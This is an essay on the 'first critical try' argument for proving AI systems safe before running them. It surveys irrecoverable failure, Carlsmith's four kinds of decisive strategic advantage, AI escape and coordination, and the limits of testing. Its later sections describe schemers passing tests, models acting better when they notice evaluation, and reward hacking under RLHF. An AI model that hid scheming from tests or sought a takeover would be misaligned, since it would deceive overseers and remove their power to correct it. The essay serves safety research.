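# The first-critical-try argument for mathematical proof in AI safety

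## The argument and the two programmes that used it

The first-critical-try argument belongs to AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Engineers made other technologies safe by building them, working out why some failed, and changing the design. The argument is that this may not work for an AI system far more capable than its builders, because one bad failure could leave nobody able to change anything. For this reason, two groups of researchers, some twenty years apart, asked for mathematical proof that such a system is safe before anyone runs it.

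Bridges show the ordinary way at work. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, according to Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and the rate later fell below 0.4% per decade. They put the improvement down to better theory, though the engineers who worked that theory out had a great many fallen bridges to study. In industry this kind of learning is now a profession. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025) lists the investigation of incidents and near misses, failure analysis and maintenance planning among its staples. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk.)

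Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, gave a popular version of the worry in a 2018 TED talk (transcript on Amara). He said that people invented fire and, after enough accidents, the fire extinguisher, and that they invented the car and, after more accidents, the traffic light, the seat belt and the airbag. For nuclear weapons and artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever a capable person can), he called learning from mistakes "a lousy strategy". He said it was better to get things right the first time, "because that might be the only time we'll get".

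Writers who argue this way tend to run the steps together. David Dalrymple (2023), in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, a statement for the British research agency ARIA, moves in one sentence from AI systems that exploit situations beyond human experience, through the unreliability of testing, to proof as the missing foundation. Taken apart, the argument has three premises:

1. With a superhuman AI system, some error would be irrecoverable. Nobody could undo it or learn from it, because the people who would have corrected it would have lost the power to do so.
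2. Trials that people can survive do not teach enough about the critical try, the attempt whose failure would prevent any further attempt.
3. A mathematical proof can give a confidence about the critical try that trials cannot.

Therefore proof should come before anyone runs the system. Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the phrase "first critical try" in 2022, but the reasoning is about two decades older.

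### An older root of the first premise

The first premise goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, which is mostly about things other than AI. Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly they affect each one. He called a harm endurable if its victims can recover, and terminal if it kills them or permanently cripples their prospects. He called a risk existential if it is both global and terminal, so that its bad outcome would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce what that life could become.

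People learned to manage earthquakes, epidemics and car accidents by going through them many times, with enough survivors each time to learn from what happened. Bostrom argued that this method fails for existential risks because "there is no opportunity to learn from errors." His first man-made example is the first atomic detonation, which some people at the time feared might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom counted it as an existential risk because the bomb's builders had to decide based on what they knew beforehand.

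The point about learning is close to a tautology, since a disaster that ends everything ends learning too. The claim that an AI system could cause such a disaster does need an argument, and Bostrom's paper gives it one short paragraph and a reference. In his example, a builder gives a superintelligent system the wrong goal by mistake. Asked to solve a mathematical problem, the system turns the matter of the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked. Bostrom adds that this happens "assuming its enormous intellectual advantage gives it the power to do so", and Premise 1 depends on that assumption.

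Critics have objected to the definition instead. In 2015 IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, published a reply to Bostrom whose author thought a catastrophe was much more likely to kill a large part of humanity than all of it. *Calamity Theory*, in the chapter *Endgame Philosophy*, criticises the definition as needlessly strict, because it puts planetary disasters full of suffering in a lesser class. Neither objection settles much here, because the number of deaths is a poor measure of whether an error is final. A disaster could kill a billion people and leave the rest able to switch the system off, while a takeover could in principle kill nobody and still be impossible to correct. If partial disasters did come first and left people in charge, they would be horrible but survivable trials, and the dispute would then be about premise 2.

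Bostrom's remedy was foresight and early preventive action, whatever sacrifices that required, rather than proof. To prevent the accidental release of self-replicating nanomachines, he suggested engineering precautions such as avoiding self-replication, making the machines depend on a rare feedstock, or keeping them in sealed environments. His text gives premise 1 its classic form, but it supports caution in general, so the argument for mathematical proof has to come from another source.

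### Friendly AI and guaranteed-safe AI

Friendly AI was the programme of Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI. In *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he dates his work on the problem to 2001. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, defined Friendly AI as AI whose benevolent motivations stay reliably stable while it improves itself. They hoped for a guarantee about what the system is trying to do, including how it rewrites its own code, which runs on an almost perfectly deterministic chip. The outside world is less deterministic, and they did not expect anyone to prove how the system's dealings with it would turn out.

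Guaranteed-safe AI dates from about 2023. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued in *Provably safe systems* that building AGI so that it provably meets human requirements is the only path to safe, controlled AGI. Dalrymple opened a line of funding at ARIA the same year, and in 2024 he and sixteen co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, defined and named the programme. They want to prove that an AI system's effects stay within a stated limit, given a mathematical description of the world it acts in. They also accept weaker guarantees, such as a sound upper bound on the probability that the system breaks the limit. The two programmes are linked through Steve Omohundro. Yudkowsky and colleagues drew on his work on why AI systems with very different goals would compete for the same resources, and he later co-wrote both the 2023 and the 2024 paper.

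### What a proof shows and what a test shows

A program of two lines is enough to see the difference. It comes from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, in *Notes on Structured Programming*, which he wrote in 1970, and it works on two numbers, *r* and *dd*:

```
dd := dd / 2
if dd ≤ r then r := r − dd
```

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. Here, the specification is that if 0 ≤ *r* < *dd* holds before the program runs, it also holds afterwards.

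Testing the program means running it on chosen inputs and checking the result. If *dd* starts at 10 and *r* at 7, the first line sets *dd* to 5 and the second sets *r* to 2. Because 2 is smaller than 5, the program passes, but only for that pair of numbers.

The proof covers all of them without running anything. At the start *r* is smaller than *dd*, so after the first line halves *dd*, *r* is smaller than twice the new *dd*. Only two cases are possible. If *dd* ≤ *r*, the second line subtracts *dd* from *r*, which leaves *r* at least 0 and smaller than *dd*. If *dd* > *r*, the second line does nothing, and *r* is already in that range. Formal verification applies this kind of reasoning to a real system, usually with a machine to check each step.

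However, the proof assumes that halving is exact. Many computers round down when they divide whole numbers, and on such a machine *dd* = 3 and *r* = 2 become *dd* = 1 and *r* = 1, which breaks the specification. The proof contains no mistake, but it applies to a machine that halves exactly. A single run with 3 and 2 would expose the fault, so a test can catch an error that a proof's assumptions rule out. Testing might also miss it, because the fault appears only when *dd* is odd and *r* is exactly one less than *dd*. A tester who drew numbers at random with *dd* near a million would meet it about once in two million runs. Someone who redid the proof with rounding included in the assumptions would get stuck at the first step and see why.

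Something similar happened to a well-known textbook program. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) reports that Jon Bentley proved and tested a short program for searching a sorted list, but that the program was still broken. It finds the midpoint by adding two positions and halving the sum, and for a very large list the sum is bigger than the computer's integers can hold. *A Survey of Binary Search* records a dispute over whether to blame the program or the integers, in other words, whether the code or the model of the machine was wrong. An example on Hackage, a library of Haskell software, shows an automatic prover finding the overflow in that line when the model includes the machine's real arithmetic.

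For an AI system, the assumptions have to cover much more than arithmetic. If the specification is that the system never takes an action likely to injure someone, the proof requires a description of which actions injure people. That description is part of the world model, a mathematical description of the environment used to predict the system's effects. A proof about an AI system is always relative to a world model and a specification, so if either contains an error, the system can be unsafe even though the proof is valid.

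Dijkstra argued for proof because there are too many cases to test. A circuit at his university multiplied pairs of 27-bit integers, and trying every pair would have taken more than 10,000 years. He concluded that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs, "but never to show their ...". Taken literally, that is too strong. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* gives the exception of a program with so few possible inputs that one can try them all, but no AI system of interest has so few.

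Proofs are hard to find but easy to check. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a 300-line Python program that can check proofs from any area of mainstream mathematics. Finding proofs is also getting easier. In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark reported that AI systems given only a specification produced both the code and a valid proof in 82% of cases in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. In all of these cases a person had already written the specification, and writing specifications gets harder as a system's work becomes more open-ended.

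### Iterative deployment

The alternative to proof is iterative deployment, which applies the bridge-builders' method to AI. A developer releases increasingly capable systems in steps and corrects each one based on its failures. This works only if people survive every failure and the failures at one step are similar enough to those at the next for the corrections to carry over.

People draw different lessons from the release of ChatGPT. OpenAI evaluated the system for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues rightly count this as evidence that serious weaknesses survive extensive testing. A defender of iterative deployment can answer that release is meant to expose such failures, and that this one was public, did limited harm, and happened while the developer could still repair it. The two sides disagree about premise 2, because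 they differ on how much such repairs teach about a system that nobody would get to repair.

### Accepting one premise and rejecting another

Some people who think hard about first tries accept only part of the argument. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026), the safety researcher Steven Byrnes draws on his years as a physicist at an engineering firm. His colleagues there built a sensor for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. They could test for heat and radiation on the ground, but they could not try the sensor in the place where it had to work. It worked the first time. Byrnes credits the engineers' deep understanding of the sensor. They had models that covered everything from the tolerances of single parts to the performance of the whole, and they ran many tests and compared the measurements with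 those models. He does not cite formal proof as a reason for the success. At least for a sensor, then, having only one try did not make proof necessary.

Byrnes fully accepts premise 1 for AI. He writes that the first time AGI systems get the chance to entrench their power irreversibly, they had better be making decisions people are happy about, "with no do-overs". He more or less accepts premise 2 as well, since he expects any safe test environment to differ badly from the world in which such systems would act. Yet he thinks the people now writing long, detailed specifications of AI behaviour are wasting their time. He argues that an AI system that could found and run a company would be valuable precisely because nobody can say in advance what it should do on a given day. He does not think a list of prohibitions would help either, because a system that follows the letter of the list will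 find the loopholes, and for one that follows the spirit, a single line against doing bad things would work as well as three hundred pages.

A proof needs a specification, so this objection applies directly to premise 3. It does not rule out the premise entirely, because Byrnes guesses that a workable specification would concern the system's motivation or disposition, which is close to what Friendly AI was meant to guarantee. But he says he does not know how to arrive at such a specification.

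Someone could reject the argument at an earlier step by agreeing that some error would be final but holding that enough survivable trials would teach people how to avoid it. Someone could also accept all three premises and have no proof to offer. Premise 3 describes what a proof would give, but it does not imply that researchers will find one in time or know what to prove. Without a proof, the conclusion becomes a prohibition rather than a research plan. Tegmark and Omohundro accept this prohibition, writing that whoever wants to be sure that an AGI meets certain requirements must "never run versions that don't provably obey them".

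## What makes a try critical

Premise 1 is that one bad run of an AI system could take away the chance of another. Without this premise, a rule against ever running an unproven system would be unreasonable, as it would be for most technologies. Yudkowsky gave the premise its best-known wording in 2022, in the third point of *AGI Ruin*, an essay on MIRI's website. He wrote that people need to get alignment (giving an AI system goals that are good for the people it affects) right on the "first critical try" at operating an AI system at a dangerous level of intelligence. He means a level at which an unaligned system kills everybody on Earth, so that nobody gets to try again.

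His examples show where he puts the threshold. One is a system that is smart enough to design a nanosystem (a set of molecule-sized machines) and whose owners have told it to build one. This system never escapes, because its owners give it the dangerous task. Another system gets onto the internet without permission and pays somebody to mix the ingredients for a nanosystem, and a third builds something smarter than itself on computers it has hacked. He also counts any system that can treat people as machinery to manipulate and has a two-way channel to them, and any system that could improve itself enough to do such things.

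Yudkowsky sets a low standard for "getting it right". He would accept a powerful AGI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he writes that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". He adds that he is not asking for provable alignment, and he repeated this in 2026.

### Being critical and being dangerous

The phrase is hard to define, and the most careful attempt is Joe Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), written when he worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith starts with the example of sipping from a bottle of water. Someone who takes a sip relies on the assumption that the water contains no deadly poison. If the assumption is false, the drinker dies and learns nothing from the mistake, so the sip is a critical try. It is still sensible, because the assumption is almost certainly true. In general, an act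 is a critical try with respect to an assumption if it relies on that assumption and would lead to a failure that counts as critical if the assumption were false.

On this account, a try is always critical with respect to a particular assumption. One developer who runs a powerful AI system may rely on the assumption that it will not attempt a takeover, while another may rely on its being too weak to succeed. Carlsmith expects many near-term safety arguments to be of the second kind. A developer who trusts a test of the system's abilities is also making a critical try if a false result would be fatal.

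The word "first" adds less than it seems to, because preventing a failure from ever happening requires every try to go well. Somebody who never wants an upset stomach from bottled water, for example, needs the first bottle and every later one to be fine. Carlsmith also imagines a scientist who wants to do a small experiment near a supervolcano. If the experiment set off an eruption that killed everyone, nobody would learn from it, but that is no reason to cancel the experiment when the evidence indicates that an eruption is extremely unlikely.

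So the chance of disaster is the product of two numbers: the chance that the assumption is false, and the chance that people cannot recover if it is. Premise 1 is about the second number. A high second number does not raise the first, but it means the first must be lower for the risk to be acceptable. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) gives the rule that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. A one-in-a-million chance of losing a warehouse is hardly worth discussing, but the same chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths.

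Carlsmith adds in a footnote that getting a critical try right doesn't always take skill. Suppose the evidence about the volcano were less clear and the scientist put the risk at 10%. Every way of doing the experiment might in fact be safe, in which case a clumsy scientist would survive as surely as a careful one. The first atomic detonation was like this, since no version of the bomb could have ignited the atmosphere. Carlsmith thinks some critical tries with AI may be like this too. Developers might worry that a system is scheming (behaving well in order to gain power later) when their training method does not in fact produce schemers. They would have survived without solving the problem, though going ahead at those odds would still have been reckless.

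### Four kinds of decisive strategic advantage

Carlsmith defines the critical try in terms of a decisive strategic advantage, which an AI or group of AIs has if it would succeed in an attempt to disempower humanity. People are safe from a takeover, whatever AI systems want, until some of those systems gain this advantage, after which people's safety depends on what the systems choose to do. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage.

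| Kind | Who has the advantage | What disaster requires |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent, with no help from other AI agents | That agent tries to take over |
| Coordination | A set of agents that are able to act together | All of them try, and they coordinate |
| Short-term correlation | A set of agents that need not act together | All of them seek power in harmful ways within a short period |
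| Long-term correlation | A set of agents that need not act together | All of them seek power in harmful ways over a long period, and people do not correct this in time |

Carlsmith counts copies of a system as a single agent if they share an origin and work towards the same outcome in the world, so a million copies of one model could together have a unilateral advantage.

He thinks people can avoid the unilateral kind, and should try to, by keeping the rest of the world strong relative to each system. That means spreading AI-driven power among many holders and improving defensive technology as fast as the systems improve. This gets much harder if one system starts far ahead, or if it can copy and improve itself very quickly. Yudkowsky is more pessimistic. In *AGI Ruin* he argues that a developer who builds only weak systems gains little, because somebody else will build a strong one within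 a year or two. He thinks preventing that requires using a system powerful enough to stop the others, and that any such system could also kill everyone.

The coordination kind is harder to avoid, because the natural defence against one superintelligent system is another. A company that fears a superintelligent hacker will want a superintelligent defender, and people who cannot follow what their AI assistant is doing will want a second AI system to watch it. If only Agents B, C and D can hold back Agent A, people might have no way to stop all four acting together. However, the agents may need unmonitored communication channels to coordinate, and developers could deny them these. Developers could also rely less on AI agents for defence and more on human work, ordinary software, and AI tools that do not pursue goals of their own. Carlsmith sees these measures as an important line of defence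 against systems only somewhat beyond human ability. He still thinks it likely that, if development continues unabated, some set of agents will eventually have this kind of advantage.

Cutting communication channels does not remove a short-term correlation advantage, since the agents do not have to agree on anything. A war or a natural disaster could make a grab for power look promising to many of them at once. So could an open rebellion by one agent, if the others hoped to share the winnings or expected its defeat to leave them worse off. The danger depends heavily on the length of the period. If people would lose only when every agent acted at the same instant, the danger would be tiny, because agents that are not in touch are very unlikely to choose the same instant. A coincidence over several days is easier to imagine. Carlsmith considers a short-term correlation advantage the hardest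 of the four kinds to avoid.

Over a longer period, failures can be further apart and still cause disaster, but people also have more time to act. For example, an agent might escape from a laboratory and copy itself onto servers in one country, and an unrelated agent might do the same elsewhere six months later. By then people may have contained the first agent and recovered full control. Disaster follows only if such escapes accumulate faster than people can find and contain them, so Carlsmith rates this kind as easier to avoid than the short-term kind.

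These four kinds do not cover every irrecoverable error. People could gradually hand over decisions to AI systems, because those who do outcompete those who do not, until they can no longer take the decisions back. This process could start before any AI system had the power to seize control, although some might well have it by the end.

### Irretrievability

By 2026 Yudkowsky thought that many people in AI safety were mishearing the phrase "first critical try". Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, restates the idea with examples from engineering and war and suggests calling it the Irretrievability Problem. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people.)

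One example is Viking 1, a lander that NASA sent to Mars in the 1970s. Nobody could repair it in person, so the engineers had built it to accept new software by radio. After six years its battery was wearing out, and on 11 November 1982 they sent an update to keep the battery from discharging too far. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The antenna then pointed the wrong way, so the lander could not receive any more updates, including one that would have undone the mistake. The engineers tried to guess where the antenna was pointing, but they never regained contact.

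The radio link let the engineers correct most software errors, but not an error that broke the link itself. Yudkowsky compares such a link to the wings of an aircraft, which hold up its weight without removing it. Similarly, people who run an AI system can correct it by means such as switching it off or retraining it, but not if the system disables those means. The comparison is only about whether a mistake can be undone, not how hard it is to avoid. As readers of the post pointed out, a test on a replica on Earth might well have caught the fault in the update.

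Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to the idea that several superintelligent systems would police one another. If the arrangement fails, he says, everyone is dead and nobody gets to try another. Carlsmith seems to disagree, since he writes of avoiding the critical try by making sure that no single system gets the advantage, but his own bottle of water example mostly supports Yudkowsky. If a failure of the guards would leave people helpless, relying on the guards is a critical try with respect to the assumption that they won't fail. The guards may still be well worth having, because that assumption could be far more likely to be true than the assumption that one unguarded system means well.

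Yudkowsky uses the Maginot Line to answer people who say that there will be many tries. France began this chain of forts in 1929, with the First World War in mind. The French command thought that a German army would need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through the forests of the Ardennes, giving France time to move its troops. In May 1940 the Germans came through faster than that, and France fell. Yudkowsky imagines a French official in 1929 who denies that the country has only one chance, because there will be many clashes between soldiers and France will not fall each time it loses a man. The official commits the fallacy of composition by concluding that France can survive the war because it can survive each clash. Yudkowsky's peacetime example is a shoe company, which can redesign a shoe many times but usually cannot start again once its money runs out.

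One reader corrected the history, citing military historians who say the Maginot Line was meant to push the German attack into Belgium, where the French field army could meet it. The line did that, but the army then lost the battle. Yudkowsky replied that French war games had shown the danger in the Ardennes and that the high command disregarded it. On either account, France could not fight the campaign again.

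A better objection from another reader is that Germany also had only one try and won, so having a single try does not by itself make failure likely. The example depends on timing too, since the French took years to build the forts and had only days to respond. If an AI crisis unfolded slowly enough for governments to halt the training of new systems partway through, its early part would not yet be critical. France also had allies abroad who later freed it, and humanity could have no such allies.

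### How many critical tries, and when

Passing one critical try does not rule out another, since someone may later build a still more powerful system that also has a decisive strategic advantage. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects several critical tries if AI systems take over AI research. In a reply to Yudkowsky's post, he describes a series of AI generations, each building and testing the next. A generation that people can trust might still build an untrustworthy one.

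The risks then compound. Kokotajlo guesses that people would pass a single critical try about two times in three if the only other problem were the usual optimism about one's own projects. For two independent tries at those odds, the chance of passing both is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, so failure is already more likely than not. More generally, if *p*ₙ is the chance of failing the *n*th try after passing all the earlier ones, the chance of passing *N* tries is

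(1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ), with *n* = *N* in the last factor.

The chance of passing every try in a long series depends heavily on whether each success makes the next try safer. If the risk of failure stays at 10% per try, people pass ten in a row about 35% of the time, and that chance falls towards zero as the series continues. If the risk starts at 10% and halves after each success, they pass even an endless series about 81% of the time.

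The series of critical tries may also end. Yudkowsky says that an aligned system above some level of ability could easily align its successor. Kokotajlo expects AI systems to find a dependable alignment method at some point, perhaps one that no human understands, but he doubts that the first generation able to deceive its makers will be able to find it. He therefore expects more than one critical try.

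People may not notice the first critical try when it happens. The engineers who sent the update to Viking 1 were trying to save a battery and did not know that it was the last command they would get to send. Carlsmith points out that the ability to take over is a matter of degree. Any attempt would have some chance of success, and that chance may rise gradually from one system to the next. A system that could take over but does not will also look much like one that could not, so people might pass a critical try without ever learning that they had faced it. Outside events can also give a system that was harmless at its release an advantage later, for example during a war or after people have handed more of their defences to AI.

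### Hard cases

A reader of Yudkowsky's post asked whether any threat of extinction is *not* a one-shot problem. Extinction is irreversible, so if "one-shot" only means irreversible, calling AI a one-shot problem adds nothing to calling it an extinction problem. The reader offered test cases, including global warming and an asteroid on its way to Earth.

The best answer in the discussion was that a try is critical when making it is likely to prevent further attempts. Suppose there is time to send two missions to deflect the asteroid. If the first fails, the engineers can study what went wrong and send the second, so the first mission is not critical. They have a deadline, but launching the first mission does not bring it closer. The first mission would be critical if its failure would shatter the asteroid into many pieces, each still deadly and now impossible to deflect. Building a shield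 close to Earth would also be a critical try, because the builders cannot see whether the shield works until the asteroid arrives, when there is no time left for another attempt.

*AGI Ruin* also treats the time limit and the single critical try as separate difficulties. Yudkowsky says that a time limit with unlimited safe retries would be a terrible challenge, as would a single critical try with unlimited time, and he thinks AI combines the two difficulties. Running several projects in parallel would help against an asteroid, since only one deflection has to succeed, but it would not help in the same way with AI, because one misaligned superintelligence could be enough for disaster even if every other project went well.

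Global warming could in principle end in something irreversible, such as the runaway release of methane that Yudkowsky mentions, but most responses to it are not critical tries. If a carbon tax or a new kind of power plant disappoints, people can try something else, though they will have lost time. Large-scale geoengineering and similar measures would be exceptions if nobody could reverse their effects. An outcome can therefore be irreversible even when no single act decides it. Launching a superintelligent system differs from a carbon tax because the system might itself prevent another attempt.

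The hardest case is when the argument is applied to the AI itself. An AI system attempting a takeover would have no data from earlier takeovers, and people might shut it down if it failed. By the same reasoning, its first attempt ought to go wrong. One reply was that the gap in intelligence would be too great for this to matter, just as an adult who had only one game of chess against a baby would still expect to win. That may be true of a vastly superhuman system, but it is less convincing for the first system that tries, since human society is much harder to predict than a chess game.

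Other replies pointed out that a system whose attempt fails unnoticed can try again, as can later systems, while people have to survive every attempt. A failed takeover could also still be a catastrophe, for instance if the system released a virus that killed everyone and then could not run the world without them. The objection still weakens the argument somewhat, because people can survive and learn from a clumsy attempt that they catch. Premise 1 does not imply that the first takeover attempt would succeed, and someone who thinks early attempts will be weak and visible has a reason to expect warnings.

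Another objection is that the system in question would be a last try rather than a first. Early general-purpose AI systems are too weak to disempower anybody, so people will have aligned, or failed to align, many of them before building one that could. On this view, "first try" is a misleading name if it just means the last system before people lose control. Earlier AI systems might also have done so much of the work that the try would hardly be humanity's. A commenter on *The Problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that if AI systems about as good as people at most skilled work exist for several years first, the wildly superhuman ones will arrive in a crucially different world.

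The objection is fair as a complaint about the word "first", but Kokotajlo's reply separates "first" from "critical". The degree to which a try is a first depends on how much it differs from everything before it. Sending new astronauts up in a capsule of a design that has already flown ten times is barely a first try. Whether a try is critical depends only on what happens if it fails. The objection is about how new the system would be, so it bears on premise 2 but not on premise 1. A critical try is one that would be the last if it failed, and it need not be the last if it succeeds.

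### The version that survives

Even given these cases, if people go on building more capable AI systems, they will probably come to rely on some assumption about those systems that, if false, could leave them unable to correct anything afterwards. The assumption may be about one system or several acting together, and people may lose this ability suddenly or gradually. The best reason to think this probable is Carlsmith's argument about AI systems that guard one another. That argument would fail if people could keep enough of their defences independent of AI agents.

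The "could" matters too, because not every failure of alignment would be final. A system might game its tests or make mistakes in an unfamiliar situation without wanting power, and people could often switch such a system off. One reader of Yudkowsky's post thought the crux was how likely a failure of alignment is to produce a schemer. Premise 1 leaves that open. It also leaves open how likely the assumption is to be false, which depends largely on how much people can learn from weaker systems before they have to rely on the assumption.

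## Whether lessons from survivable trials carry over

People will run, study and correct a great many AI systems before they run one that nobody could correct. Premise 2 is that this experience will not teach them enough. Whether it does depends on transfer, the degree to which the lessons of survivable trials hold in the critical one. There are two reasons to expect little transfer. The first is novelty, a problem in every field of engineering. The critical system, or its situation, may differ from everything people have tested. The second is strategy, which hardly any field of engineering has to deal with. A system that can tell a test from a real chance at power may behave well in the test because it can tell the difference.

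### Novelty

Yudkowsky's main example of novelty, in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, is the Mars Observer space probe. NASA approved the mission in 1984 and launched it in September 1992, at a cost of $813 million. In August 1993, after 330 days of flight and three days before the probe was due to enter orbit around Mars, NASA lost contact with it for good. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the flight, collected in the feed lines, and exploded when the engine restarted.

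NASA's engineers had experience from earlier probes, ground tests meant to resemble conditions in space, and physics that was effectively exact for their purpose. But no test on Earth could reproduce eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity. Yudkowsky accepts that the engineers had learned a lot and that the probe would have failed much sooner without the tests, but he concludes that what they had learned wasn't enough.

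One lost probe shows that good tests can miss a fatal fault, but not how often they do. The solar-probe sensor that Byrnes's colleagues built worked the first time. So the example supports the argument only if the gap between the tests and the critical try is wider for AI than for spacecraft. Yudkowsky thinks this is obvious. NASA understood the conditions in space far better than anyone understands what goes on inside current AI systems, let alone superhuman ones. And people can safely experiment only on systems too weak to kill everyone, so they can never directly test one that is strong enough to do so.

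In his reply to the essay, Kokotajlo describes some possible differences. A new AI model usually combines several design and training changes that the developer has tested separately or at small scale. A system that ran a company's whole research programme would also encounter far more new ideas than it did in testing, and these might change its goals. He compares this to running a car for a day in the workshop and then for ten years in Texan dust and Canadian snow.

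Holden Karnofsky's *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022) also uses cars as a comparison. Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, wishes that AI safety research were like car safety research. A test crash gives a fairly good idea of what would happen in a real one, and if the test misses something, the worst case tends to be a few accidents and a recall. He gives four reasons why AI is different, two of which concern novelty. Studying systems with less than human ability may be like studying human medicine only in mice. And methods that made human-level systems safe might still fail on systems far beyond human ability, because nobody has ever dealt with such systems.

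A trial can also fail to reveal a problem because nobody knows what to look for. John Wentworth (2022), an independent alignment researcher, gives the example of leaded petrol in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. It made engines run more smoothly and slowly poisoned the public. No laboratory test of an engine would have shown the harm. That would have required a test on a large population over decades, which is in effect what public use of the petrol was. Wentworth also imagines somebody who asks an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator that people can build in a garage. The generator works as promised, and its owner shares the plans online without thinking to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. No number of successful trials would have led the owner to ask.

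Asking an AI system what to look for helps only people who can check the answer. Wentworth gives the example of a medieval lord who watches an enemy make gunpowder out of dung, coal and brimstone. If one adviser says the powder will explode and another says the work is a ceremony that lets the enemy see distant places, the lord doesn't know enough to tell which of them is right.

Carlsmith answers the argument from novelty with the example of the moon landing. He says people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, generally by practising in lower-stakes settings that are similar enough to the real one. Two months before the landing, for example, NASA flew a rehearsal that took the lander to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface and back. Carlsmith thinks the core of the worry about first critical tries is that people can't do this with AI. He insists that this claim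 does not follow from having only one try.

A reader of his essay suggested that in some cases people can learn enough from trials but *won't* without a huge effort. The distinction affects policy, because people need a substitute for trials, such as proof, if they can't learn enough from them, but better trials and more time if the only obstacle is the effort required.

### Strategy

Yudkowsky argues that safe tests can mislead because they are safe. Lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they can be trusted with a billion, since a patient thief would repay the ten dollars and keep the billion. Karnofsky finds the same problem in *King Lear*, where two of Lear's daughters flatter him while he is dividing up his kingdom and turn on him once they have it. Karnofsky argues that an AI system with almost any ambitious aim might work out that passing every test is the best way to reach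 a position where it no longer has to pass them.

Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a system is a schemer, and suppose a trustworthy system always passes their tests. If a schemer also always passes, the chance stays at 10% no matter how many tests the system passes. If a schemer is clumsy and passes only half the time, one pass lowers the chance to about 5%, and five independent passes lower it to about 0.3%. Behavioural tests can therefore give strong evidence against clumsy scheming but almost none against skilled scheming.

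The Mars Observer could not detect whether it was in a vacuum chamber or in space, so it could not behave differently because it was being tested. Kokotajlo imagines spacecraft software with a variable that engineers must set to 1 in every test and to 0 only when astronauts are on board. Much of the program depends on this variable, and the engineers can't read the code. No sensible engineer would trust a test of that spacecraft, because the software could behave differently with astronauts on board.

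In a similar case, the US Environmental Protection Agency found in 2015 that Volkswagen had programmed engines to switch on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars gave off up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. Karnofsky guesses that regulators caught this by testing cars on the road and working out how the device operated. There is no equivalent of a road test for the critical try, because it would mean giving an AI system a real chance to disempower humanity and seeing whether it did.

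Correcting the failures that tests reveal could make the remaining ones harder to find. Karnofsky points out that if developers change the training of a system that deceives people and then see less deception, the system may have become more honest, better at deceiving, or better at judging when it would get caught. He compares this to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who won the Tour de France seven times while officials disqualified many of his rivals for doping. Investigators later concluded that Armstrong had led an exceptionally sophisticated doping programme. A system that behaves whenever it might get caught could still be useful if developers audited it often enough, but it would stop being safe once they could no longer act on what they found.

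Wentworth argues that problems can go unseen even when nobody means to hide them. He imagines a software executive who cuts programmers' pay when error messages appear on his dashboard. The messages disappear because the programmers stop their code from reporting errors, but customers have as much trouble as before. Wentworth thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its behaviour, has the same effect. It removes the problems that raters notice and favours the ones they miss. One system that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hold its hand in front of the ball, so that it looked to a human observer as if it were grasping it. That system was far too simple to plan to deceive anyone, so this problem would remain even if no AI system ever schemed.

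One commenter objected that Wentworth divides the possible worlds too neatly into those where trial and error works and those where it fails. The commenter argued that RLHF fixes some problems and hides others, and that the question is whether it fixes enough for survival. Wentworth replied that companies will fix visible problems anyway because their customers complain, so safety researchers add little by working on those. This may be good advice on how researchers should spend their time, but it doesn't show how many dangerous problems stay hidden. Wentworth put the chance that trial and error fails for AGI at close to 100%. The commenter noted that Wentworth relied partly on a long passage by Paul Christiano about the gap between what people measure and what they want, and that Christiano thinks the effect is far weaker.

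### Models that notice a test

Experimental evidence suggests that AI models behave better when they think someone is testing them. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. As a stand-in for scheming, they measured "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. They then trained models to reason about written rules against such behaviour before acting.

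The researchers tested whether the training carried over using 26 sets of tests, with more than 180 situations very unlike those in training. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. On its face this is an excellent result, and it shows that some lessons do carry over to new situations.

However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness lowered the rate of covert actions and that a lack of it raised the rate. They therefore could not rule out that covert actions became much rarer partly because the models noticed the tests, which makes the experiment a real example of Karnofsky's Lance Armstrong problem.

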